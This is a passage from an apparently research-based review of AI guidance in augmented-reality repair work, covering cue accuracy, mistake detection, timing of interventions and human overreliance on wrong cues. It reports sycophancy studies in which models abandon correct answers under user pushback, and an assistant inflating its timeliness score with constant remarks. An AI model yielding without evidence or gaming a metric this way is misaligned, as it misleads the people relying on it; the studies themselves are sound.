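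The team's 15 queries produced 100 steps. The text was right in 96 steps, the type of cue in 90 and the key part in 97, but everything was right in only 65. The plan contained an error in 17 steps, and in another 18 the plan was right but the cue was faulty or misplaced. The team's counts for the separate cue types add up to 68 correct steps, so one of these figures must be slightly off. The 65% is a strict score, since the team marked a highlight on a printer's paper handle as an error because a movement cue would have suited the step better, although the highlight would still have helped. The 96% for text overstates how good the AR guidance was, because a correct sentence next to a misplaced arrow gives the user two conflicting instructions.

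In a further test, the team gave the system correct plans and checked 20 steps for each type of cue.

| Cue | Correct | Typical delay | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight | 90% | 3.3 s | Wrong choice among small, similar parts, such as piano keys |
| Movement in a line | 80% | 4.0 s | Wrong end position |
| Rotation | 70% | 4.1 s | Arrow turns the wrong way |
| Hand gesture | 75% | 3.3 s | Hand appears behind the object, such as a drill handle |
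| Tool | 75% | 3.3 s, or 29 s if the system has to create the 3D model | Wrong small part, or tool at the wrong angle |
| Timer | 100% | 3.3 s | None |

The rotation errors are probably the hardest for a user to catch. The system always found the right axis but sometimes reversed the direction. At the pump, such an arrow would curve around the filter housing but point in the direction that tightens it. Anyone can see that a virtual hand is floating behind a drill, but a technician would have to know which way the housing unscrews to notice that the arrow is backwards.

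Some newer systems generate an image or video of the step in the user's own surroundings. *Generative Tutorial* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's image and video models on 15 physical tasks and found at least one fault in 67 of 86 images and 82 of 90 videos. In one LEGO step, the image showed two pieces joined end to end when the instruction was to stack them. The researchers looked for 27 kinds of fault, including abrupt motion and hidden details, so not every faulty image or video would cause a mistake. They ran the test in April 2026 and again in August with newer, lighter models. The average time per image fell from 25.7 to 12.2 seconds, but the number of faults in the images rose from 49 to 69.

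### Step tracking and timing

Xu and colleagues tested Pro²Assist, their assistant for AR glasses, on labelled moments from ten tasks, such as making tea and putting up a tent. It identified the current step correctly 93.6% of the time. It was less accurate (77.2%) at detecting whether the user had just started the step, was in the middle of it, was about to finish it or was moving on. Its choice of whether to offer help was correct 86.9% of the time, and missed and false prompts were each below 8%.

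The team split these moments at random, so training and test examples could come from the same recording, which probably made the test easier. A harder test used recordings of people wearing the glasses for three tasks not in the training data. Accuracy on that test fell to 82.2% for the current step, 71.0% for progress within it, and 75.3% for whether to offer help.

Xu and colleagues also scored how promptly help arrived. If help is useful from time $t_0$ to time $t_1$, a prompt for the right step at time $t$ scores

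$$\exp\left(-\frac{t-t_0}{t_1-t_0}\right)$$

A prompt at the start of the useful period scores 1, and one at the last moment scores about 0.37. A prompt for the wrong step, or outside the period, scores 0. The average score on the unfamiliar tasks was 67.2%. An assistant could get that score by always prompting about 40% of the way through the period, or by prompting right at the start two times in three and scoring 0 the rest of the time. A technician would find the consistently late assistant much easier to work with.

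Some of the delay comes from hardware. Pro²Assist needed about half a second to process a moment on a powerful desktop graphics card and 4.5 seconds on a small portable computer, plus about a third of a second for communication. A technician could close the wrong valve during a five-second delay, although the same delay hardly matters while they are fetching a wrench.

### Detecting mistakes

Many tests of mistake detection reuse older collections of egocentric video (video filmed from the wearer's viewpoint). The survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) describes HoloAssist, a collection of 166 hours of people doing manual tasks while a remote instructor watches and advises them. In *Can Multi-Modal LLMs Provide Live Step-by-Step Task Guidance?*, Bhattacharyya, Xu and colleagues (2025) turned CaptainCook4D, a collection of cooking videos with and without errors, into a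 test of live guidance.

Recognising a step is easier than noticing that someone has done it badly. In *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video*, Feldman, Shimshoni and Dror (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, to compare kitchen videos with written recipes as the action unfolded. Their better version had an F1 score of 93.6% for identifying and locating steps and 84.1% for telling mistakes from correct actions. F1 combines precision (the share of detections that are right) and recall (the share of real cases that the system finds).

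The system was weakest on "slips", the mistakes that matter most. A slip is an action that fails to achieve its purpose and needs repair, such as pouring water into the wrong bowl. The system found 11 of 19 slips, and only 11 of the 20 actions it labelled as slips were real slips. It found 28 of 33 "modifications", which often do no harm, such as stirring with a knife instead of a spoon.

Accuracy alone can hide such failures. The same model without the special training judged 88.7% of actions correctly, but its F1 score was 8.9%. Since 621 of the 694 test actions were correct, a system that never raised an alarm would also be right about 89% of the time.

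Other systems judge a recording only after it has ended. Ozsoy, Doorenbos and colleagues (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of VLMs for Zero-shot Procedural Mistake Detection*, found that a large general-purpose model with no special training slightly outperformed the best specialised systems on five recipes, with an average F1 score of 41.0% against 39.0%. Such systems could be useful for inspecting finished work, but their results would come too late to stop a technician from unscrewing a pressurised housing.

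### Deciding when to speak

A live assistant also has to choose its moments. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GuideMe*, tested this with videos of cooking, exercise and other tasks. Some test moments called for guidance and others for silence. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed silent at about 11% of the moments that called for guidance, but spoke at about 83% of those that called for silence. For GPT-5.2 the figures were about 30% and 70%, and for Gemini 3 Pro about 35% and 52%. (Liu and colleagues give 22% for Gemini 3 Pro's missed interventions, but that appears to be a share of all test moments, including the ones that called for silence.)

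Well-timed guidance could still be wrong. In one case, the reference answer was a warning to use marinara, not salsa. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 model instead congratulated the cook on picking up the sauce and gave the amount to add.

Newer models have replaced the ones in that test, but live guidance still scores poorly. *FLUID* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 3.8 Live and other systems with human instructors. It scored each necessary intervention from 0 to 1 for correct content at a useful time. When the assistant had to speak without being asked, Gemini averaged 0.063 on one set of recordings and 0.020 on HoloAssist, while the human instructors averaged 0.921 and 0.881. The researchers built the answer key from what those same instructors said, which inflates the humans' scores but can hardly explain such a large gap.

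Part of the problem is timing. When the researchers made Gemini speak at the right moments and no others, its score for unprompted guidance on the first set rose from 0.063 to 0.259. Also telling it what had just happened in the video raised the score to 0.354, but it was still far behind the instructors.

An assistant can also raise its score by talking constantly. One version of the researchers' own assistant more than doubled its score for timely guidance by making about 15 unprompted remarks a minute. Only 2% of those remarks matched something an instructor had said at a suitable time, and over 60% repeated earlier ones. A technician would soon stop listening and might miss an important remark.

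The benchmarks can also mislead. Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Interventions*, introduced Ego-MC-Bench, which tests whether models correct cooks as mistakes happen. Chen (2026), in *Speak When You See It*, tested a timer that used no video. It raised an alarm 25 seconds into every step and marked the step complete at 30 seconds. Its F1 score for mistakes was 0.373, higher than every published result (0.27 at most) and the 0.324 that Chen measured for Qwen3.8-Max, a large 2026 model. The timer would be useless as an assistant because it confirmed no steps at the right time, but its score shows that a system can get a respectable result for mistakes without using the video.

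The timer does well partly because the test accepts an alarm up to 15 seconds before or after the labelled mistake. At the pump, a warning 15 seconds after the technician started unscrewing the pressurised housing would still count as correct. Chen also found that Qwen3.8-Max raised a false alarm during 52.9% of the steps that people did correctly.

Training can make a model rely more on the video. Chen trained a small model on pairs of moments from the same recording. Both moments came the same length of time after a step began, but only one called for a response. The trained model could tell finished steps from unfinished ones in 90 to 92% of matched pairs, and mistakes from correct work in 75 to 77%.

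### How errors accumulate

A guided job needs many correct instructions in a row. If each of 16 instructions is right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 16 are right is

$$0.95^{16} \approx 0.44$$

More than half of such jobs would therefore contain at least one wrong instruction, although the average is 0.8 per job. For a job to have a 90% chance of containing no errors, each of its 16 instructions would have to be right about 99.3% of the time.

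Real errors aren't independent, because several can have the same cause. Suppose the glasses mistake the pump for a different model in 5% of jobs and get all 16 instructions wrong in those jobs, but make no errors in the others. Each instruction is still right 95% of the time, but now 95% of jobs have no errors. Poor lighting or a part that looks like its neighbour would have a similar but milder effect.

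One error can also cause others. Many tests give the model a correct record of the conversation so far, even if its own earlier instructions were wrong. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time with such a record, but in real use every instruction after its first mistake is also wrong. The chance of a perfect job is still 44%, but the average number of wrong instructions rises from 0.8 to about 5.4.

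That is an extreme case, but tests do show that early errors can cause later ones. When Liu and colleagues made models rely on their own earlier outputs, Gemini 3 Pro's missed interventions rose from 23.1% to 36.4% of all test moments, and Doubao's from 6.1% to 50.9%. Feldman and colleagues built a version of their system with separate components, and its F1 score for slips was 54.5% when the earlier components were right but 37.5% overall. Pro²Assist checks each prediction against recent ones to limit this problem, and its step accuracy fell by more than 20% without that check.

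The assistant can correct some errors without the user's help. When one user of Pro²Assist reached for cinnamon, the assistant thought the user was reaching for the banana slices next to it, but it recovered once the user picked up the cinnamon. Other errors persist until the user objects, and an early objection can prevent a series of errors if the assistant responds to it properly.

### What the assistant does after a rejection

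When a technician says "that's the wrong valve", the assistant should revise its instruction only if the instruction was wrong. Abandoning a correct answer to please the user is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people at the expense of accuracy.

Accepting every rejection would be a poor policy, even with a competent user. Take the technician from the earlier calculation, who rejects half of the wrong suggestions and one in twenty of the correct ones. If the AI is right 90% of the time, 1,000 suggestions lead to 50 justified rejections and 45 mistaken ones, so about 53% of rejections are justified. If the AI is right 99% of the time, there are 5 justified rejections and 49.5 mistaken ones, so only about 9% are justified. A more accurate assistant therefore has more reason to ask the user to check again before it changes the instruction. Rejections backed by a reason, such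 as a label that the technician has just read out, deserve more weight.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes "unsupported-yielding", giving up a correct answer when the user pushes back without new information, from "rational-updating", correcting a wrong answer after the user supplies relevant evidence. As the title indicates, reducing sycophancy can make a model worse at accepting justified corrections. An assistant that never gave way would pass a test of unsupported yielding, but it would keep pointing to the wrong valve after the technician had read out the label.

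Models differ widely in how they respond to pushback. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 scripted exchanges with eleven leading models. In each, the model had already committed to an answer. They compared its behavior with and without a line of pushback from the user. Where a question had a true answer, one model worked through it again and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without showing any reasoning, a difference that a simple count of changed answers would not show.

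The wording of the objection also mattered. Some objections asserted the opposite answer ("it's the other valve"), and others expressed doubt ("are you sure?"). The models that changed their answers most often after assertions were generally not the ones that did so most often after doubt, so a test with one kind of objection is a poor guide to how models respond to the other. Models changed their answers more readily when they were close to undecided, but they sometimes changed answers they were certain of. On yes-or-no questions, objections also made them more likely to answer "no", which could look like a sensible correction when "no" was right.

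It is uncertain how far these results apply to AR guidance. An assistant with a live view of the pump could check the objection against the image, but if it misread the valve the first time, it may well misread it again.

### What tests without a user cannot show

Most of these benchmarks replay recorded video. The person in the recording never hears the model's advice, so they can't follow it, question it or notice that it is wrong. As Feldman and colleagues acknowledge, replay doesn't show whether an alert would be useful or whether the person would recover from an error. An arrow that any technician would see is wrong also counts the same as a wrong arrow that nobody would question.

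Each recording also shows only one way an instructor might have helped. Instructors said nothing after about 70% of completed steps in a dataset where users worked largely at their own pace, compared with about 22% in HoloAssist, where users depended more on instruction. Zhao, Peng and their team note that an instructor's silence doesn't prove that a remark would have been wrong, so some guidance counted as unnecessary in these tests might have been welcome.

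The same technology can look better in user studies than in technical tests. In the Guided Reality study, 16 people tried two machines. When they cleaned a printer's scanner, their error rate was 10.4% with the system's cues and 17.1% with a plain arrow. But the researchers had prepared the steps in advance, so participants didn't face the planning errors from the technical test. In Wu and colleagues' study, 24 people did better work with generated pictures and videos than with clips from ordinary tutorials, despite the high rate of faults in the earlier test. The researchers had chosen everyday tasks, such as setting a table, in which people could compare the picture with the result in front of them, but a technician can't check the pressure inside a filter housing that way.

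## Experiments in which visual cues were sometimes wrong

Some researchers put people in headsets and deliberately give them wrong cues, because recorded video can't show whether someone would notice a wrong arrow. Most of these experiments involve one choice at a time, such as picking out an object in a room.

An overlay could plausibly make wrong advice either easier or harder to reject. If a tablet displays a diagram with the inlet valve marked, the technician has to find that valve on the real pump, which takes attention that could go into checking the advice. An arrow on the valve itself should therefore leave more time to think. But the technician might also notice an error while matching the diagram to the pump, and the arrow removes that opportunity. It also draws the eye straight to one part, so the technician may never look at the pump without the AI's answer on it.

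### A see-through building and a map

Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, expected the overlay to help. (This is a different team from the one behind GuideMe.) They had 32 people, aged 18 to 28, stand in a real two-floor building wearing an Apple Vision Pro headset. In each trial, participants had 20 seconds to decide which of four virtual coffee machines would get them a coffee soonest. The answer depended on the walking distance $d$ in metres and the number of people in line $n$:

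$$T = d + 15n$$

The result is in seconds, assuming a walking speed of one metre per second. A machine 40 metres away with one person waiting would take 55 seconds, while one 20 metres away with three people waiting would take 65.

Participants used two displays, each with and without AI suggestions. The "X-ray" view drew the inside of the building at full size over the real walls, with virtual people queuing at each machine. The minimap, also shown in the headset, was a flat floor plan with the same information.

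In every eight trials, the simulated AI suggested the best machine five times, a mediocre one twice and the worst one once. It scored 0.75 on average, with 1 point for the best machine, 0.5 for a mediocre one and 0 for the worst. Participants knew that the AI could be wrong, but not how often, and they got no feedback on their choices.

| | X-ray view | Minimap |
|---|---|---|
| Median score without AI | 0.66 | 0.88 |
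| Median score with AI | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Overreliance per eight trials | 1.41 | 0.72 |
| Underreliance per eight trials | 1.63 | 0.84 |
| Average response time without AI | 13.8 s | 11.8 s |
| Average response time with AI | 13.0 s | 12.1 s |

With the X-ray view, the typical participant would have done better to accept every suggestion, since only three in eight were wrong. People followed roughly half of the wrong suggestions with the X-ray view and a quarter with the minimap. Their confidence did not differ significantly between the displays, so X-ray users apparently didn't notice that they were choosing worse.

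Liu and colleagues conclude that the main problem was overreliance. They compare the results with random choice, which would produce 0.75 cases of overreliance and 4.25 of underreliance per eight trials. X-ray users overrelied more often than that and underrelied less often, but anyone who takes advice at all will tend to differ from random choice in this way. Both kinds of error were almost twice as common with the X-ray view as with the minimap, which looks more like general difficulty with the task than excessive trust alone.

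The scores without AI also point to general difficulty. A person who misjudges a distance may choose a bad machine that the AI happened to suggest as well, and this counts as overreliance even if the person ignored the AI. We can estimate how often that would happen. Let $o$ be the chance that someone without AI picks the best machine, $s$ the chance of picking either mediocre one, and $w$ the chance of picking the worst. Over eight trials, the expected number of coincidences is

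$$2 \times \frac{s}{2} + w = s + w = 1 - o$$

The average score without AI is $o + s/2$. A score of 0.66 means that $o$ is between 0.32 and 0.66, so coincidence would account for 0.34 to 0.68 cases with the X-ray view. The same calculation gives 0.12 to 0.24 for the minimap. Subtracting these coincidental cases leaves about 0.7 to 1.1 cases with the X-ray view and 0.5 to 0.6 with the minimap. This estimate is rough because it treats median scores as averages, but it suggests that the AI misled people with both displays, probably more with the X-ray view, and that some of the gap came from the scene being harder to read.

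In interviews, some participants said they underestimated the walk to a machine because they could see it through a wall, and others said they couldn't count a queue because the virtual people overlapped. With the minimap, 22 of the 32 participants usually made their own choice first and then checked it against the AI's. With the X-ray view, they often started from the AI's suggestion, and some said they trusted it more because it looked realistic in the building.

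The response times may also reflect less careful checking. X-ray users had to turn their heads to find the machines. After the researchers subtracted the time it took to find the first two machines, people using the X-ray view with AI decided in 11.2 seconds, compared with 12.1 for the minimap. Without AI, the difference was not significant. Liu and colleagues suggest that people thought less carefully when the AI's answer appeared in the scene, but people may also have been thinking during the subtracted search time.

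The X-ray view helped people locate the machine they had chosen. When asked to point to it, the typical participant made no mistakes with the X-ray view but was wrong 8% of the time with the minimap. An overlay could therefore lead people to a worse choice while helping them carry it out.

An arrow on a pump should cause fewer of these perceptual problems, because the technician doesn't have to judge a walking route through walls. An overlay that shows pipes hidden inside a wall would be more like the X-ray view.

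### An arrow and a picture

In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) used a task closer to finding a part. Their 56 participants, from an introductory psychology course, sat in a room with 48 objects made of coloured toy bricks. In each trial, a HoloLens 2 headset displayed a picture of one object for five seconds, then the participant had to find it. The cue was a world-anchored arrow that pointed to the object, a minimap with a box around it, or a picture of it that stayed in view. Some trials had no cue.

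The cues were always right for half of the participants. The other half were warned in the instructions that the cues might not be reliable, and saw wrong cues in two of the 12 trials with each cue (17%). When a cue was wrong, the object was missing and a look-alike with a different colour and shape was in the room instead. The correct response was then to select a blue block that meant "not present".

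People were correct 89% of the time when the arrow was right, but only 13% when it was wrong. With the picture, accuracy fell from 80% to 43%. (The paper also gives 57% as the share of correct rejections with the picture, but later gives an error rate of about 60%, which fits the 43%.) There were only 56 wrong trials per cue, so people rejected the wrong arrow about 7 times and the look-alike about 24 times with the picture. Even so, the difference was statistically clear.

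Warden and colleagues explain the difference with a model of how long a search takes. Without a cue, a person checks objects one by one and finds the right one, on average, about halfway through:

$$\text{No cue: } a + \frac{nT}{2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of objects, $T$ is the time to check one, and $a$ is the time needed to confirm the choice and respond. An arrow leaves only one object to check, and a minimap adds some time, $m$, for matching the map to the room:

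$$\text{Arrow: } a + T \qquad \text{Minimap: } a + T + m$$

A picture doesn't give the location, but it lets people skip a number of objects, $x$, that are obviously different, such as those of the wrong colour. The confirmation time also changes, from $a$ to $a'$:

$$\text{Picture: } a' + \frac{(n-x)T}{2}$$

People were about 10 seconds faster with the arrow than with no cue, and about two seconds faster than with the minimap. If people check 24 of the 48 objects on average without a cue and only one with the arrow, each check takes about 0.4 seconds.

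People took about 15 seconds longer with the picture than with the arrow, and longer than with no cue at all. Skipping objects can only shorten a search, so the extra time must have come from checking each object more carefully, confirming the choice more carefully, or both. People using the arrow had to compare the object in front of them with their memory of a picture that had disappeared several seconds earlier, while those who still had the picture in view could compare the two directly and see that a brick was the wrong colour. They also had to look around the room, whereas the arrow led people straight to one candidate that looked about right.

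The comparison is somewhat biased against the arrow. In Warden and colleagues' wrong-cue trials, the arrow pointed to the wrong object, but the picture still showed the right one, which wasn't in the room. A guidance system that confuses two valves might also show a picture of the wrong valve, and comparing the picture with the valve would then seem to confirm the mistake. At the pump, a picture would be more useful if it came from the manufacturer's manual than if the same faulty detector had chosen it.

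People also took longer to reject a wrong arrow, averaging 41 seconds when they correctly rejected it and 11 seconds when they followed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to confirming that the object was missing, since checking all 48 objects at 0.4 seconds each takes about 19 seconds. A technician who suspects the arrow is wrong may face a similar choice between tightening the marked bolt now and searching for the right one, and may give up searching if it takes half a minute at every step.

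Despite these failures, people were slightly more accurate overall with the arrow than with the picture. Weighting the accuracy figures by how often the cues were wrong gives about 76% with the arrow, 74% with the picture, and 65% without a cue. Always following the cues would have been right 83% of the time. People scored lower than that because they also made mistakes when the cue was right.

For every 100 trials, the picture led to about 5 fewer mistakes than the arrow when the cue was wrong, but about 7.5 more when the cue was right. The picture therefore causes less harm if a mistake after a wrong cue is more than 1.5 times as harmful as one after a right cue. That is a low threshold for work on pressurised equipment, though this comparison ignores the picture's extra 15 seconds. Using the arrow to find a part and a reference picture to confirm it might give most of the benefit of both,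 but Warden and colleagues didn't test the combination.

### Whether a panel is safer

When the cues were wrong in Warden and colleagues' experiment, the minimap did almost as badly as the arrow, even though it wasn't anchored to anything in the room. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the minimap did much better than the overlay, probably because it gave users different information. Liu and colleagues' coffee map showed the distances and queues, which were all people needed to check the AI's choice. Warden and colleagues' map of the toy bricks showed where the suggested object was, but people had to rely on memory to check whether it was the right one.

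A panel is therefore not necessarily safer than an overlay. A technician has more to check when an arrow appears next to a clear picture of the valve's label than when a tablet displays the instruction "close the valve on the left". World anchoring may still add to the problem by bringing people to a plausible answer sooner, but neither experiment isolates that effect. To isolate it, researchers would have to present the same information on a panel and as a world-anchored overlay, and check that people could read both equally well.

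### The lumberjack trade-off

Automation researchers call the pattern in the arrow results the "lumberjack" principle. The more an automated aid helps when it is right, the more performance suffers when it is wrong, just as a taller tree falls harder. Warden and colleagues take the principle from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, which found that more automation generally improved routine performance but made performance worse when the automation failed. The danger was greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. When an arrow shows a technician which valve to close, the system has already chosen the action, even though the technician still turns the valve.

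The principle fits Warden and colleagues' results well, since the arrow was the best cue when right and, along with the minimap, the worst when wrong. It doesn't fit Liu and colleagues' results, where the X-ray view did worse than the minimap both with and without AI. A display can be bad in both situations, so poor performance after an error isn't evidence that it helps the rest of the time.

The meta-analysis compared degrees of automation, but a similar problem could arise when the same system becomes more accurate. Warden and colleagues note that people are often less likely to catch a failure when the automation is more reliable, because they come to expect it to be right. This would lower $h$ in the earlier formula as the AI improves. Warden and colleagues tested only one error rate, so they couldn't measure how quickly this happens with AR cues, and they suggest varying the error rate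 in future experiments.

The errors in these experiments were scripted. NUILab, a research group that studies AR displays, lists a 2024 follow-up, *Beyond the Wizard of Oz*, in which the mistakes came from a real machine-learning system. The follow-up also found signs of automation bias, which makes it less likely that the original result came from an artificial choice of look-alikes.

### When the cue is right but something else is wrong

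Users sometimes focus so closely on a correct cue that they miss something else, which is called attentional tunnelling. For example, an arrow may correctly mark the inlet valve while water drips from a hose clamp nearby. The technician has no wrong suggestion to reject, but if they miss the leak because of the guidance, it is an omission error.

Much of the early evidence comes from military research by Michelle Yeh, Christopher Wickens and others. In one experiment, participants searched for military targets, and a nuclear device sometimes appeared without warning. They were told to give it priority over everything else, but they were still more likely to detect the ordinary targets they expected. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, found that cues helped people find expected targets but drew attention away from unexpected ones. People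 noticed more unexpected targets when the cues were only partly reliable, presumably because they kept looking around for themselves.

In Yeh and Wickens's *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), 16 military personnel flew a simulated drone and searched for camouflaged targets with cues that were right either 100% or 75% of the time. Warden and colleagues report that in this earlier research, an arrow in a helmet display was more helpful than a handheld display when it was right, but more harmful when it marked something that wasn't a target.

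In a follow-up, *Head Up versus Head Down*, Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003) compared a helmet display, whose overlay can clutter the view, with a handheld display, which makes people look down. An account of two such experiments, *Head-Up vs. Head-Down*, reports that imprecise cues still helped overall, with a slight loss once they were off by more than 7.5 degrees. Less precise cues also made people trust the system less, and they then paid attention to a wider area after the automation unexpectedly failed. Displaying uncertainty honestly, for example by marking an area instead of a single bolt, might have a similar effect without deliberately making the cues worse.

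Pilots using head-up displays seem to face the same problem. Warden and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of displays that line up symbols with the world outside the cockpit. These displays helped pilots use the information shown but made them worse at detecting events the displays didn't show.

In *Inattentional blindness increased with augmented reality surgical navigation*, Dixon and colleagues had surgeons and senior trainees perform a navigation task on a cadaver with an endoscope, a thin camera used inside the body. Some saw navigation outlines drawn over the endoscope picture, and others saw the same outlines on a second monitor. Those with the overlay were less likely to notice a foreign object that the researchers had left near the target. The two groups did not differ significantly in speed or accuracy. This study comes closer than the other experiments to comparing the same information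 on an overlay and a second monitor, but it measured whether surgeons noticed something unexpected, not whether they rejected wrong advice.

### Misplaced and misleading overlays

An AI can choose the right object and still mark the wrong one if the headset misjudges the direction of the user's head. Gottsacker, Choudhary and colleagues studied this error with 18 people in *Investigating the relationships between user behaviors and tracking factors on task performance* (2024). The simulated scene showed life-sized images of people sitting in groups of three, about ten metres away. One person in each group wore a red armband, and the others wore blue. Participants had to select everyone with a red armband, and the headset displayed a red diamond above each of those people.

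In some trials, the researchers moved the diamonds sideways by one or two degrees. At ten metres, this is about 17 or 35 centimetres, enough to make it unclear whose head the diamond is above. The researchers also told participants how to use the display: rely only on the diamonds, check the diamonds against the armbands, start with the armbands and then check the diamonds, or use only the armbands.

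People who relied only on the diamonds made significantly more mistakes than everyone else, whether the diamonds were shifted by one degree or two. Even without added error, they missed about one person in red and wrongly selected about one in blue for every ten targets. When people also looked at the armbands, shifting the diamonds did not significantly increase their mistakes. In a second experiment, where the diamonds jittered instead of shifting to one side, relying on them alone also led to worse performance.

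These results show that checking can work very well when the evidence is close by and easy to read. They don't show how often people check on their own, because the researchers told participants whether to check. Warden and colleagues' participants also knew they should check, but most still followed the wrong arrow. The results probably differ because a red armband is easier to check at a glance than a remembered arrangement of toy bricks.

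In AR repairs, the effect of a tracking error depends on distance. At one metre, an error of two degrees moves an arrow by about 3.5 centimetres. This shift hardly matters for a large valve handle, but in a row of screws it could put the arrow on the wrong one. Participants in Gottsacker and colleagues' study trusted the display significantly less with each extra degree of error. Users have no visible reason to be careful when an arrow sits neatly on the wrong screw, as they would if it floated beside its target.

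People can also learn to ignore an overlay that is wrong often enough. *The Impact of Manipulative Content on Human Performance in Augmented Reality*, a master's thesis (Anspach, 2025), analysed 16 people playing a memory game with 16 playing cards. Players turned over two cards at a time to find pairs with the same value and colour. After a player had seen a card, a label stayed beside it for the rest of the round. Depending on the round, the labels were correct, false, irrelevant (facts about platypuses) or a mixture, and one round had no labels.

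Players turned over an average of 13.4 pairs with correct labels, 17.3 with no labels and 19.3 with false ones. They made no memory errors with correct labels and about three per round with false ones. The comparison with correct labels supports Anspach's conclusion that misleading labels harmed performance, but the difference between false labels and no labels wasn't significant. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate harm.

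Several players recognised that the labels were false and ignored them. Some used them as a reminder of which cards they had already seen. Others confused the false labels with the cards they had memorised, and some kept describing the labels as hints even when they were obviously wrong. An overlay can do harm even when nobody believes it. The platypus facts slowed players down more clearly than the false labels did, and players took 134 seconds with them, compared with 91 seconds without labels.

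People learn to reject a label that is false throughout a round much more easily than an arrow that is right five times in six. The players also saw the real card beside its label, so each new card gave them another chance to notice the contradiction. People have less reason to suspect AR guidance that is usually right, and many steps in a guided task don't reveal the correct answer so clearly.

### One choice and a whole procedure

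Apart from the card game, these tasks consist mostly of separate choices. Choosing the wrong coffee machine doesn't affect the next trial, and a person who selects the wrong toy object doesn't have to build anything with it. In a repair, one mistake can change the next step. If a technician closes the wrong valve, water may still be flowing when they open the housing, and they may notice the mistake too late to prevent harm.

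A procedure could make wrong cues easier or harder to catch. A bolt that won't fit gives the technician feedback that Warden and colleagues' participants never had, and a technician who knows the job may notice that a step is out of order. But a long series of correct steps may make the technician less careful, and stopping to check interrupts the work. The participants in the two main experiments were mostly students with no experience of the task, so their rejection rates of 13% or 43% aren't reliable estimates for trained technicians. Experiments with wrong verbal or written steps are closer to real AR guidance, because participants have to decide whether an instruction makes sense within a task as well as whether it marks the right object.

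## Experiments in which step-by-step instructions were wrong

Step-by-step guidance can help a great deal when it is right, so users have good reason to follow it. In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, Bellos, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 12 university students to make tea, pinwheel sandwiches and a dessert quesadilla, and to apply a tourniquet. The students did each task three times, in varying order: with only its name and goal, with paper instructions, and with an AI agent that guided them through a HoloLens 2 headset. The table gives the results for first attempts.

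| Help on the first attempt | Tasks completed successfully | Steps with errors | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 38.8% | 106 s |
| Paper instructions | 29% | 18.4% | 144 s |
| AR agent | 70% | 16.4% | 187 s |

Students succeeded far more often with the agent than with paper, although they made errors in nearly the same share of steps. The agent may mainly have prevented the mistakes that ruin a whole task. The groups were probably small, since the percentages could come from as few as 5 attempts without help, 7 with paper and 10 with the agent.

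People also seem to have learned the task from the agent. Of those who started with it, 67% later succeeded without help, compared with 50% of those who started with paper. A user who has learned the right steps can more easily notice a wrong one later. But Bellos and colleagues planted no errors and did not report how often students rejected the agent's guidance. The students rated the relevance of its answers at 2.67 out of 5, so some of the guidance was probably unhelpful.

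Tang, Owen and colleagues (2002) reported in *Experimental evaluation of augmented reality in object assembly task* that 3D instructions laid over the workspace reduced assembly errors by 82%. Their results also suggested that the computer took over some of the person's mental effort. This helps when the instructions are right, but the saved effort may include the thinking that would reveal a wrong instruction.

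### A juice mixer and three wrong instructions

Few experiments deliberately include wrong instructions in a hands-on AR procedure. Rejc (2026) did so with 18 people who had never used the machine in the study, for a University of Vienna master's thesis titled *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance*. CUI 2026, a conference on conversational interfaces, accepted the thesis's findings on wrong guidance as a short paper.

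The machine, called the Juice Mixer, is a laboratory stand-in for industrial equipment, with six vessels, temperature and acidity sensors, and a panel of pump switches. Participants wore a HoloLens 2 and mixed coloured water. They could get instructions from a language-model assistant, which replied in speech and text, or from a manual displayed in the headset. Virtual boxes marked the relevant parts of the machine.

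All participants did the same three tasks in the same order. For the first task, which had 16 substeps, the assistant worked from an altered copy of the manual with three wrong instructions, so it was right about 81% of the time. For the other two tasks, it worked from the correct manual. Participants could read the correct manual during all three tasks, and the relevant page appeared beside the assistant's answer. Rejc did not tell participants about the errors until the end.

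| Correct instruction | Altered instruction | How a participant could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Put red water in the smaller vessel and plain water in the larger one | Put red water in the smaller vessel, then fill the smaller vessel with "only water" | The instruction contradicts itself |
| Fit the lid, then push the sensors into their ports | Insert the sensors, then put the lid on top of them | The picture in the manual shows where the sensors go |
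| Use the switch for pump 4 to pump the water | Use the switch for pump 3 | Only by checking the manual or the machine |

Eleven of the 18 participants (61%) followed at least one wrong instruction. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 80%. Five people followed one wrong instruction, two followed two and four followed all three, so participants followed 21 of the 54 wrong instructions (39%) in total.

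Some people were much more likely than others to follow the errors. Seven people followed none of the three wrong instructions, and four followed all three, accounting for 12 of the 21 cases. If everyone had had the same 39% chance of following each wrong instruction, we would expect about four people to follow none and about one to follow all three. The 39% average therefore describes few participants well, and a company that tested its glasses on a few careful workers could easily miss the problem.

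The number of participants who followed the error fell from eight (44%) to six (33%) over the three wrong instructions. That change is too small to show that people were learning to check, especially as the errors differed in kind. More strikingly, eight people apparently followed the instruction that contradicted itself. But the assistant composed its own answers from the altered manual, so the contradiction may not always have been as obvious as it is in the table.

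### What following the errors cost

Participants who followed at least one wrong instruction completed 69.3% of the substeps in the first task correctly, compared with 94.2% for those who followed none. Rejc also found a strong negative correlation (−.76) between the number of wrong instructions people followed and their performance. This is partly true by construction, because a person who follows a wrong instruction gets that substep wrong.

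The 11 people who followed errors did so 1.91 times each on average. In a task with 16 substeps, we estimate that this lowers the score by about 12 percentage points, roughly half of the 25-point gap. The other half comes from about two additional wrong substeps per person.

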